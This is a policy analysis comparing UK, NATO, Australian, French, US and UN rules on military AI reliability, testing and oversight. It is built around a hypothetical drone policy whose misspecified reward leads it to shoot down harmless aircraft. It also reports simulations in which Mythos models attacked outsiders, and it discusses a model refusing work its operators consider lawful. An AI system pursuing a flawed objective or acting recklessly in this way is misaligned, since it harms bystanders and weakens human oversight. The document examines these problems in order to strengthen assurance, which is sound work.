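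Publication 936 gives ethics more force than the Pentagon's system does, where the 2021 memorandum gave its working council no power to block anything. Under Publication 936, a project with unacceptable ethical risks must stop until those risks are manageable. Forces must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This rule should ground Policy B's fleet after the first shootdown, but that would be too late to protect anyone in the aircraft that was shot down.

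Each of the ministry's organizations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. These officers must satisfy themselves that AI from abroad meets British policy too. If Britain bought the interceptors from an American firm, the officer would have good reason to ask for the reward function, but no provision requires the firm to supply it.

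The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) explains that these officers make sure that suitable processes exist and that problems can reach senior people. It says they are not developers, testers or certifiers and are not responsible for assuring individual systems, though their job title could easily mislead people about this. An officer could therefore truthfully report that the Army has a good process for ethical risk while Policy B is passing through it.

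### Signs of use

Some organizations were using a draft of Publication 936, at least informally, before its release. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) list the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among those furthest ahead in applying it, and record a warning that "Responsible AI is not free".

The UK Ministry of Defence reported that 17 organizations had nominated a senior officer by October 2025, and that over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. It still described its implementation of responsible AI as at a "formative stage", and all the officers' statements identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Work to turn the policy into practical guidance for particular systems was unfinished. The report describes processes and staffing but gives no example in which applying the rules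 revealed a flawed objective, so it can't show how well they would work for Policy B.

The intended second part of Publication 936 exists, but outsiders can't check its requirements. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's science laboratory, describes Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not currently available to the public. Part 2 was due to contain the scales for rating ethical risk, so the public can't tell how bad an outcome must be before it is referred to a minister.

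In 2026, the Defence AI Centre published an AI Practitioner's Handbook organized around the stages of a system's life, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026), a structured review of the directive, examines the practical difficulties of implementing Part 1.

Publication 936 requires monitoring of a model's performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that contracts do not yet set concrete terms for this duty. A contractor that has only agreed to deliver working drones may not have to report what they shoot at a year later.

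The UK government's *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce in 2026 to get AI to frontline forces faster. Faster delivery is compatible with assurance if the checks start early, but the shortage of specialists makes that harder.

### NATO's principles and its missing certificate

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use with its first AI strategy in October 2021. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The list resembles the Pentagon's five principles with lawfulness added.

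Under its reliability principle, NATO calls for testing and assuring an AI application's safety, security and robustness throughout its life, including through certification. NATO kept the term "robustness", which the Pentagon had replaced with "effectiveness".

Verification and validation appear under explainability and traceability instead, which is an odd place for them. Validation might show that Policy B is bad for the base even if nobody could explain how the drones choose their targets, and a perfectly traceable fleet could still shoot down helicopters.

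NATO covers unintended behavior under governability, which it defines in nearly the same words as the Pentagon. It also wants its members to develop and use AI systems according to their "intended functions". Policy B violates this if its intended function is to defend the base, but not if it is to destroy whatever enters the zone. NATO's principles are political commitments, not law, and its members choose between those descriptions. The members also do nearly all the testing and approve their own weapons.

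In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that was supposed to make the alliance's AI principles more concrete. The board aimed to finish it by the end of that year. Companies and public institutions could have used the standard to check that their AI projects were consistent with international law and NATO's values.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles and called for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The network would draw on test centers linked to DIANA, NATO's program for new defense technology. In November 2024, almost a year after the original target date, the UK Ministry of Defence still described NATO's certification standard as under development. NATO does not appear to have published it since.

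A common certificate would help allies that buy each other's AI, because a British senior officer could rely on it instead of starting a new inquiry into American drones. But a certificate based on the principles' wording could go to Policy B, which has a well-defined use and excellent test results. The certificate would be much more informative if the assessor had to read the reward and compare it with the mission.

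### Australia and France

Australia focuses on the people who make decisions. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) commits the department to a risk-based approach that "preserves individual accountability" for decisions and outcomes involving AI. The department's summary, *Artificial intelligence*, lists lawfulness and adherence to "values-based principles" as separate obligations.

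Naming an accountable person is a good start because it gives someone a personal reason to ask how the drones behave, but it doesn't help that person find a flaw in the drones' reward function. A commander could accept full responsibility for the fleet after seeing only tests with an empty sky.

An older Australian document, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), is closer to engineering practice. This technical report from the department's scientists puts safety and testing under "trust", one of five headings for ethical AI. It also proposes that contractors on riskier projects write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The government could then require contractors to address ethics under a contract, as it already requires hazard analyses. But the report is not official policy, and a contractor's plan would cover the reward only if the government asked about it.

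France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, made a different distinction in a 2021 opinion, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting weapons with some autonomous functions. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, and act without a human commander assessing the situation. A partly autonomous weapon has to stay within the mission and limits its commanders set.

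The French committee therefore treats one kind of unintended behavior, a machine giving itself a new task, as grounds for ruling out the weapon, which is stricter than a duty to switch the system off afterward. But Policy B never changes its rules. It carries out the objective its developers gave it, inside the zone its commanders chose, so it would meet the committee's standard. France's procurement agency, the DGA, would have to find the mistake through its ordinary weapons testing.

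The French approach is better suited to a system that keeps learning after it is deployed. If the drones retrained themselves after each raid and began attacking a new kind of aircraft, the committee's objection would apply directly, whereas a reviewer elsewhere might have to argue about whether retraining had created a new weapon.

### The Political Declaration and the 2026 summit

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including the United Kingdom, Australia, France and Germany, but not Russia or China.

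The declaration spreads much of the Pentagon's vocabulary to other countries. Under it, states should rigorously test and assure the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI within well-defined uses, and ensure that systems that keep learning do not lose critical safety features. States should also have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to switch off a system that shows unintended behavior.

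The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy lists testing, legal review, training and oversight by senior officials together as responsible practices, without dividing them into ethical and technical measures. It places unintended behavior under the "risks of failures", but a fleet running Policy B works as designed, so its behavior may not count as a failure. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has the same problem. Another measure in the declaration asks states to design AI to fulfill its "intended functions". This gives a government a slightly stronger basis for objecting to the drones' reward, provided the government has described the function properly.

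Governments have also held a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint that linked reliability with safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences. Support fell at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. That document, also non-binding, affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for risk assessments, robust testing and clear chains of command.

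### The UN draft on autonomous weapons

A more ambitious text came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members, who decide by consensus, asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding.

The group's Dutch chair revised the draft from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiation in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, a description the interceptor drones would fit.

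The group adopted a weaker report in September 2026. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarizes the Washington Post's investigation of how that happened. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. On the last day, in a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats pushed through deletions that included three safeguards:

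- systems should operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- users should take ethical considerations into account
- people should review the military targets that an AI system identifies before an attack

The draft thus listed reliability separately from ethics, unlike the American, British and NATO principles, and lost both.

When an objective is misspecified, losing human review of targets matters most. Policy B is reliable, since it hits what it aims at, and it is predictable once somebody has watched it fly. But a person checking each target could recognize a medical helicopter without knowing anything about the reward. Ten attackers arriving together might not leave enough time for this review, and the UK Ministry of Defence argues that a ship may need to fire on hypersonic weapons faster than a human can react. People would have to find the mistake in a system that fires that quickly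 before deploying it.

According to Tan, the Post also pointed out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. The deletions may still be consistent with the directive. A government can change its own directive whenever it likes, so it may accept a safeguard at home that it would refuse to promise other countries.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have had eleven non-binding guiding principles since 2019. One makes risk assessment and mitigation part of the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons that use emerging technology, but it includes no test for unintended behavior.

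### Where each text puts the problem

| Document | Where reliability sits | Where unintended behavior sits | Who signs or has accepted it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 policy | Ethical principle | Both safety and the ethical principle of harm mitigation | Second Permanent Secretary for ethics, Permanent Secretary for safety | Yes, as ministry policy |
| UK Ministry of Defence, Publication 936 | Ethical principle, with engineering rules to support it | Reliability, ethical risk, hazard analysis and testing | Depends on the ethical risk rating, with separate acceptance for safety | Yes where it says "must", though teams can tailor it |
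| NATO principles, 2021 | Principle of responsible use | Governability | All NATO members | Politically, not legally |
| Australia's 2021 method | "Trust", together with safety and testing | No single heading | Contractors would write an assurance plan | No |
| French ethics opinion, 2021 | Mostly left to weapons testing | An ethical limit on weapons that change their own rules | Military commanders set the mission and limits | Advisory |
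| Political Declaration, 2023 | Testing and assurance | Safeguards against failures | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024 | No |
| Summits in 2024 and 2026 | Safeguards and testing | Safeguards against unintended consequences, in the 2024 text | About 60 states in 2024, 35 in 2026 | No |
| UN draft, before the September 2026 cuts | Its own requirement, separate from ethics | Partly covered by "predictable" operation | More than 70 states accepted it as a basis for negotiation | No |

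Texts with more signatories generally require less. Publication 936 binds only one ministry, and it is the only text in the table that recommends justifying the measures used to optimize a system. The intergovernmental agreements focus on testing a system and switching it off, and they let each country decide what the system is supposed to do.

Classing reliability as an ethical principle also doesn't determine how much engineering work follows. NATO and the UK both class it that way, but the UK backs the principle with rules on data, requirements and verification, while NATO did not yet have its certificate. A program manager would learn more from checking whether a text assigns someone a task than from reading its headings.

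### How the November 2026 meeting ended

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start treaty negotiations based on the experts' work. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

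Løvold (2026) describes the talks in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though he advocates a treaty. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all the operative wording was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

Supporters then gave up one element after another. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 a.m. the draft no longer contained them.

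The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding text. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and whether it will restore the deleted language on reliability and target review. Russia and the United States can each block a binding instrument or the return of that language. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to work outside the convention.

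## Has US policy since 2026 moved control of AI behavior from ethics to assurance?

The Pentagon put reliability and control on its list of ethical principles in 2020. Two documents from 2026 treat them differently. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum that gives "responsible AI" a new meaning (Department of War, 2026). On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that places reliability and control under "assurance" and never uses the word "ethical".

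### "Responsible AI" in the January strategy

The strategy is mostly about speed. It launches seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and orders the CDAO to measure how quickly those projects field their systems. One section deals with responsible AI, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

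Neither demand concerns whether a system does what its commander wants. The section doesn't mention the 2020 principles, human judgment or testing. Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He also told the CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum, so documents such as the Responsible AI Toolkit could change without anyone repealing the principles.

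An "any lawful use" clause governs what the customer may do with a system, but does not determine how the system will behave. If the base's interceptor drones came with such a clause, their supplier could not object to how the base used them, but the drones could still be running Policy B, the hypothetical policy that shoots down harmless aircraft along with attackers.

One sentence in the strategy does seem to address misaligned behavior. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue what people want, but in a large bureaucracy it can also mean getting every office to agree, and the surrounding passage about adoption rates fits either reading. If Hegseth meant the first, the Pentagon has accepted some misaligned behavior in exchange for speed,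 with no limit on how much or in which systems. That is a poor trade for software that picks targets, though it may be a fair one for software that summarizes email.

Speed can also help validation. The strategy calls for giving operators AI and gathering feedback within days. A base commander who tried the drones early, among ordinary air traffic, could find the fault long before a formal test. The order to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release is harder to defend, because showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without an error, or 100 a day for the whole month.

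### Testing as a "blocker"

Defense One (2026) reported that the "blockers" the strategy sets out to eliminate include responsible AI and ethical considerations. The memorandum's own list doesn't mention ethics. It includes data sharing, security approvals for software, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring, and other policies that slow down fielding. The inclusion of testing and certification should worry anyone who hoped that engineering would take over from ethics.

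To clear these obstacles, the under secretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Most of the Pentagon's AI checks are non-statutory. The 2024 testing manual is department policy, and so are the testing duties and senior review in Directive 3000.09, although the Pentagon must tell Congress if it waives the review. The board can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons programs before full production. But a cheap interceptor drone could easily fall below the cost threshold for a major program, and the board might then be able to waive nearly all of its testing.

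The memorandum doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or to consult the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The under secretary who sets up the board also has a conflicting job, which is to help decide in the senior review whether an autonomous weapon is ready.

### Four properties and their definitions

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, every AI technology these agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under accountability, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders are accountable for meeting those obligations.

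Emelia Probasco proposed something similar in 2022: replacing the Pentagon's broad engineering principles with ordinary engineering terms. On paper, then, control of AI behavior has moved from ethics to assurance. How much this helps when a system has the wrong objective depends on the definitions. The table applies those definitions to Policy B and to a fleet that had the right reward but learned to attack anything low and fast.

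| Property | The ability to... | Policy B | Drones that learned "low and fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Passes, because the requirement counts every object as a target | Fail, if the given conditions include a helicopter flying low and fast |
| Robustness | "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | Passes, if it keeps hitting objects in fog or under jamming | Fail once harmless aircraft fly in ways that training didn't include |
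| Steerability | "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives" | Passes | Fail |
| Controllability | "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" | Passes, if people can see the results and recall the drones | Pass on the same condition |

Steerability is the new idea. It has no counterpart in the 2020 principles, and it is the closest any of the Pentagon's governing policies has come to requiring that AI be aligned. It covers cases where a system has learned the wrong goal, for which the Pentagon's guidebook has only the awkward term "overfitting". Testers could measure steerability by changing the objective and checking whether the behavior follows. If the engineers raised the penalty for shooting harmless aircraft and retrained the fleet, but it still attacked everything flying low and fast, it would be poorly steerable.

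Policy B would do very well on that test because the drones' behavior changes with the reward. The testers would learn that engineers can give the fleet any objective they like, but not which objective the engineers should have chosen.

The limitation comes from the words "a given set of objectives". A program office that follows this definition has to show only that its system pursues the objectives it received. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, paraphrases the standard as AI that is "steerable to the commander's intent". That would be a better rule, because a commander intends to spare medical helicopters even if no one has written that down. Reliability has the same limitation, since a system can work "as required" even if the requirement is flawed.

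Controllability is more useful than it first appears because it includes monitoring "outcomes". A person who monitors outcomes rather than scores will see that harmless aircraft are being shot down. But corrective action is required only "as needed", so someone must first recognize that it is needed.

The assurance pillar also calls for validation, which could expose a wrong objective before the drones reached the base. But the memorandum's stated purpose for testing is narrower: to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Three of these are standard computer security goals, and none concerns whether the system suits the mission. The adaptation pillar is more relevant because it requires technologies "optimized for their intended use". A reviewer could cite that line against Policy B if the program had described the intended use as defending the base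 rather than destroying whatever enters the zone.

The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" has the same gap. It covers recovery from degraded performance and from lost or leaked data, including malfunctions and attacks. Policy B's performance never degrades, so the definition would not clearly cover its shootdowns. The term appears nowhere else in the public text and may matter mainly for a classified annex.

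### What the 2024 rules asked for

Memorandum 11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That presumably includes the framework for AI governance and risk management issued alongside it. The framework banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others that it classed as high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency had to test it under realistic conditions, have it reviewed by someone who had not helped develop it, and write down its intended purpose, expected benefits and risks. The 2024 memorandum also defined AI safety to include reducing harm from the "unintended behavior" of models, a phrase that Memorandum 11 doesn't use.

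The written purpose and the outside reviewer were the most useful parts of the framework for catching a misspecified objective. A reviewer who read that the drones were meant to protect a base, and then saw them shoot down four harmless aircraft, could see the problem without knowing anything about the reward. But the framework did not specifically ask for the reward, and a purpose statement could repeat the mistake in the requirement.

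Small Wars Journal (2026) concluded that Memorandum 11 keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirements for several layers of review before deployment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was harsher, calling the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights and privacy "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

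The comparison is less one-sided on reliability. The four properties apply to every AI technology the agencies adopt, while the 2024 minimum practices applied only to high-impact uses. The Council on Foreign Relations also points out that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST, the civilian standards agency, for voluntary testing, whereas the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. An agency can enforce a contract term, but it can hold the supplier only to the requirement as written. Its own testers know its missions better than a civilian agency would, though they are also less independent.

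### Documents due in September and October

Memorandum 11 leaves the detail to other documents, most of them due within 90 or 120 days.

| Due date in 2026 | Document | Public by early December? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update to Directive 3000.09 | No |
| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Apparently not |
| 3 September | Roadmap for computing power, including an AI test range | Apparently not |
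| 3 September | Classified annex | Not meant for publication |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Apparently not |
| 3 October | Standardized methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Apparently not |

The common testing methods matter most here because they could define validation to include checking the objective. The methods aren't public, but officials may still have met the deadline. The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence only had to submit them to two White House officials by October. The methods are then to be published "where appropriate", and parts may be classified.

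The methods may be better at testing security than at testing whether a system suits its mission. The NSA is an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and the memorandum specifically calls for methods of "conformity verification", which normally means checking a system against a specification. The memorandum gives no role to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose manual still excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI.

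The governance policy could restore some of what the 2024 framework required. The White House wants it to be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, a 2025 budget office memorandum that sets rules for civilian agencies. Those rules call for testing and impact assessments before agencies use high-impact AI.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, concerned a supplier's values rather than a mistake in an objective. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the Pentagon's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro caused tension over these limits. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain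 risk, treating the company as a possible danger to military systems.

The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Both decisions can be in force at once because they concern different designations. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

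The government has a serious argument that a unit relying on an AI planning tool needs to know the supplier won't disable or change it during an operation. Memorandum 11 makes this part of assurance by requiring contract clauses or other means to prevent companies from disabling or degrading a system that forces rely on, or materially modifying it without government approval. There is also a democratic argument that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country uses force. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

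Anthropic's limit on weapons can be defended on engineering grounds as well as moral ones. Engine makers publish operating limits, and air forces don't regard them as interference. The recklessness Anthropic found in its own models after the cybersecurity incidents is a good reason for a supplier to keep a model away from weapons. The limit on surveillance is different, because a model could carry out mass surveillance very reliably. The objection is to the use itself, and the company had reason to doubt that "any lawful use" would resolve that objection. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that it isn't clear whether the lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to set that limit.

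The dispute also complicates the idea of misaligned behavior. Suppose a model refuses to help plan a strike that its operators consider lawful. If its developer trained it to refuse, it is behaving as the developer intended but not as the operator intended. The government's contract terms settle whose intention counts, and a customer can reasonably insist on that. But no one can tell from those terms what objectives a model has. Deleting a usage policy from a contract doesn't change the trained model, and usually only the supplier can retrain it thoroughly. So in practice, steerability depends on the companies whose influence over their models the government regards as a threat.

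The approval rule for modifications can also delay safety improvements. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so an agency running the older model would want the update quickly, though it should also want time to test it.

Memorandum 11 orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for testing and other purposes. Breaking Defense interpreted the memorandum as welcoming every AI company except Anthropic, with a waiver that could allow the NSA to keep using Claude Mythos.

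### The Senate bill

Congress may write its own AI rules into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill introduced two days earlier by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions.

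That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), contains five duties that closely match the Pentagon's 2020 principles but does not call them ethical. Personnel must remain responsible for AI, understand it adequately and test it throughout its life, and operators must be able to switch it off when it shows "unintended or illegal behavior". The principle on bias changed the most, from the Pentagon's promise of "deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias to a requirement for deliberate steps to ensure accuracy. The committee also borrowed from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which keeps the older vocabulary and requires the Pentagon to develop and use these systems according to "ethical and legal principles".

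If Congress put these duties, including testing, into law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

#### Human judgment

The committee's draft requires systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as essentially banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, or from applying lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the text doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. Coons and Reed offered a partial answer by sorting weapons into two levels, based on how much danger they would pose if they failed "to act as designed". The interceptor drones would probably fall into the higher level, because a malfunction could kill someone, but the test doesn't cover the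 danger from drones that work as designed.

#### Review

Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify a system before prototyping or formal development and again, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before fielding. Starting at prototyping is an improvement because engineers may already be choosing a reward by then. Each verification would expire after three years. As in Directive 3000.09, the criterion on risks to non-targets applies only at the first stage. Before fielding, officials would have to confirm that someone is monitoring for changes that could make a system act inconsistently with "the intent for the system". The directive's version refers only to failures, so the bill's wording is better suited to a wrong objective, although Policy B could go wrong without any change.

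Little of this would apply to the base's drones, because the bill exempts much the same defensive weapons as the directive. The directive exempts them only from the senior review, but the bill also exempts them from its five duties and seemingly from its testing section, which covers only systems subject to the bill's general policy. The directive's testing rules would still apply to the drones, but the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive those rules because they are department policy.

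#### Testing and incidents

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the systems the bill does cover work as anticipated under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. This would be a large new job for an office that lost staff in 2025 and, the Arms Control Association reports, would lose two-thirds of its funding under the Pentagon's latest budget request. The committee's draft may also divide the work. According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the commander of a proposed robotics command would become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. That commander would know what the systems were for, which helps with validation, but might also want them delivered quickly.

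The draft's incident repository would include Policy B's shootdowns because it covers unintended behavior as well as failures. But the shootdowns might not count as an AI incident under Memorandum 11's definition of incident response.

### The House and what happens next

The House Armed Services Committee's version would go further in scope by directing the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would cover planning software that the directive may now leave out. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change". Early in the war with Iran, NOTUS reports, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't clear that an AI system selected the school, but even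 software that ranks targets perfectly according to its data would repeat that kind of error.

A separate bipartisan bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI for the first five years after it became law, Axios reports. This would be an effective check on errors from a misspecified objective, because the second source would not share the AI's reward or training data. The bill exempts missile defense, where there is often no time to check a second source.

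By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the authorization act, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers must agree on a single text before the President can sign it. If they don't finish before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bills lapse and the next Congress must start again.

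## Is misaligned behavior better handled as an ethical matter or a verification matter?

Until Congress or the Pentagon changes the rules, the base's interceptor drones would have to go through the checks in the table below. Suppose the drones run Policy B, which shoots down harmless aircraft because it is rewarded for destroying any object, and the Army's written requirement contains the same mistake.

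| Check | Question for the reviewers | Standard they judge by | Would it stop Policy B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Is the AI responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable? | Five principles with no pass mark | Probably not, since the drones have a defined use, good records and an off switch |
| Requirements | Does the Army need this, and can testers measure it? | The Army's own judgment | Only if someone asks what else flies near the base |
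| Developmental test | Does the fleet meet its requirement? | The written requirement | No, unless testers take the AI guidebook's advice and read the reward |
| Safety analysis | How could the fleet kill people by accident? | Severity and probability, with an official accepting the remaining risk | Probably, if the contract calls for the analysis |
| Legal review | Could forces use the fleet lawfully? | The law of war | No, though a lawyer who knew about the shootdowns could restrict where it flies |
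| Senior review | Does the design account for risks to non-targets? | What commanders and operators intend | It could, but these drones are probably exempt |
| Operational test | Is the fleet effective and suitable in realistic conditions? | The mission and the requirements | Only if harmless aircraft fly in the test and officials act on the report |
| Monitoring | Has anything changed since fielding? | Earlier performance | Only after it has shot something down |

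Six of these checks apply to the drones before they reach the base. If each check independently had a 50 percent chance of catching Policy B, all six would miss it in only 1 out of 64 programs.

But they aren't independent. Suppose that in 40 percent of programs the planners assume an empty sky, and that the requirement, the test range and the lawyers' file all repeat the assumption, so every check misses. To keep an even chance overall, each check would have to catch Policy B in five out of six of the remaining programs. The chance that all six miss it is then

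0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)⁶ ≈ 0.40

A seventh check would halve the 1.6 percent if it were independent, but would barely change the 40 percent if it relied on the same plan. These numbers are invented, but Wood and Hamilton point out that the legal review, the senior review and testing do all draw on the same evidence.

The reviewers may not see each other's findings either. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them CDAO staff, warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that the Pentagon's performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics reviews traditionally "operate in isolation". In their example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realizing that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

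The exemption from the senior review covers only operator-supervised weapons, and the drones may not qualify. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires such weapons to be designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If Policy B can bring down four harmless aircraft before the supervisor reacts, the fleet arguably doesn't meet that requirement. The Army could ask the directive's working group for advice, but it would first have to know about the shootdowns.

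According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth told senior officials in a memo dated 5 November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use a counter-drone weapon as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. The task force's legal adviser will pass finished legal reviews to the General Counsel. The new version of the memo also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular government lawyer, though this may only be a correction, because it removes other references to that lawyer's post too.

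### Gaps that might come from the ethical label

Treating reliability and control as ethical matters could explain several weaknesses in the American system. Most of these weaknesses are easy to document, but showing that this classification caused them is much harder.

| Gap | Does it exist? | Did the ethical label cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| No office owns the objective | Shown by documents | Partly shown, by how the directive divides up requirements |
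| The principles have no pass mark | Shown by documents | Inferred |
| Programs don't log these failures as defects | Inferred | Inferred |
| AI outside weapons gets fewer checks | Shown by documents | Apparently not |
| A memorandum can end an ethics program, while some testing duties are in statute | Shown by documents | Inferred, with exceptions on both sides |

The label most clearly affects who is responsible for the training objective. The Department of Defense's directive assigns no one to compare that objective with what the commander wants, and it discusses testable requirements for the AI mainly in terms of the ethical principles, so people could easily assume that the ethics staff are responsible for the objective.

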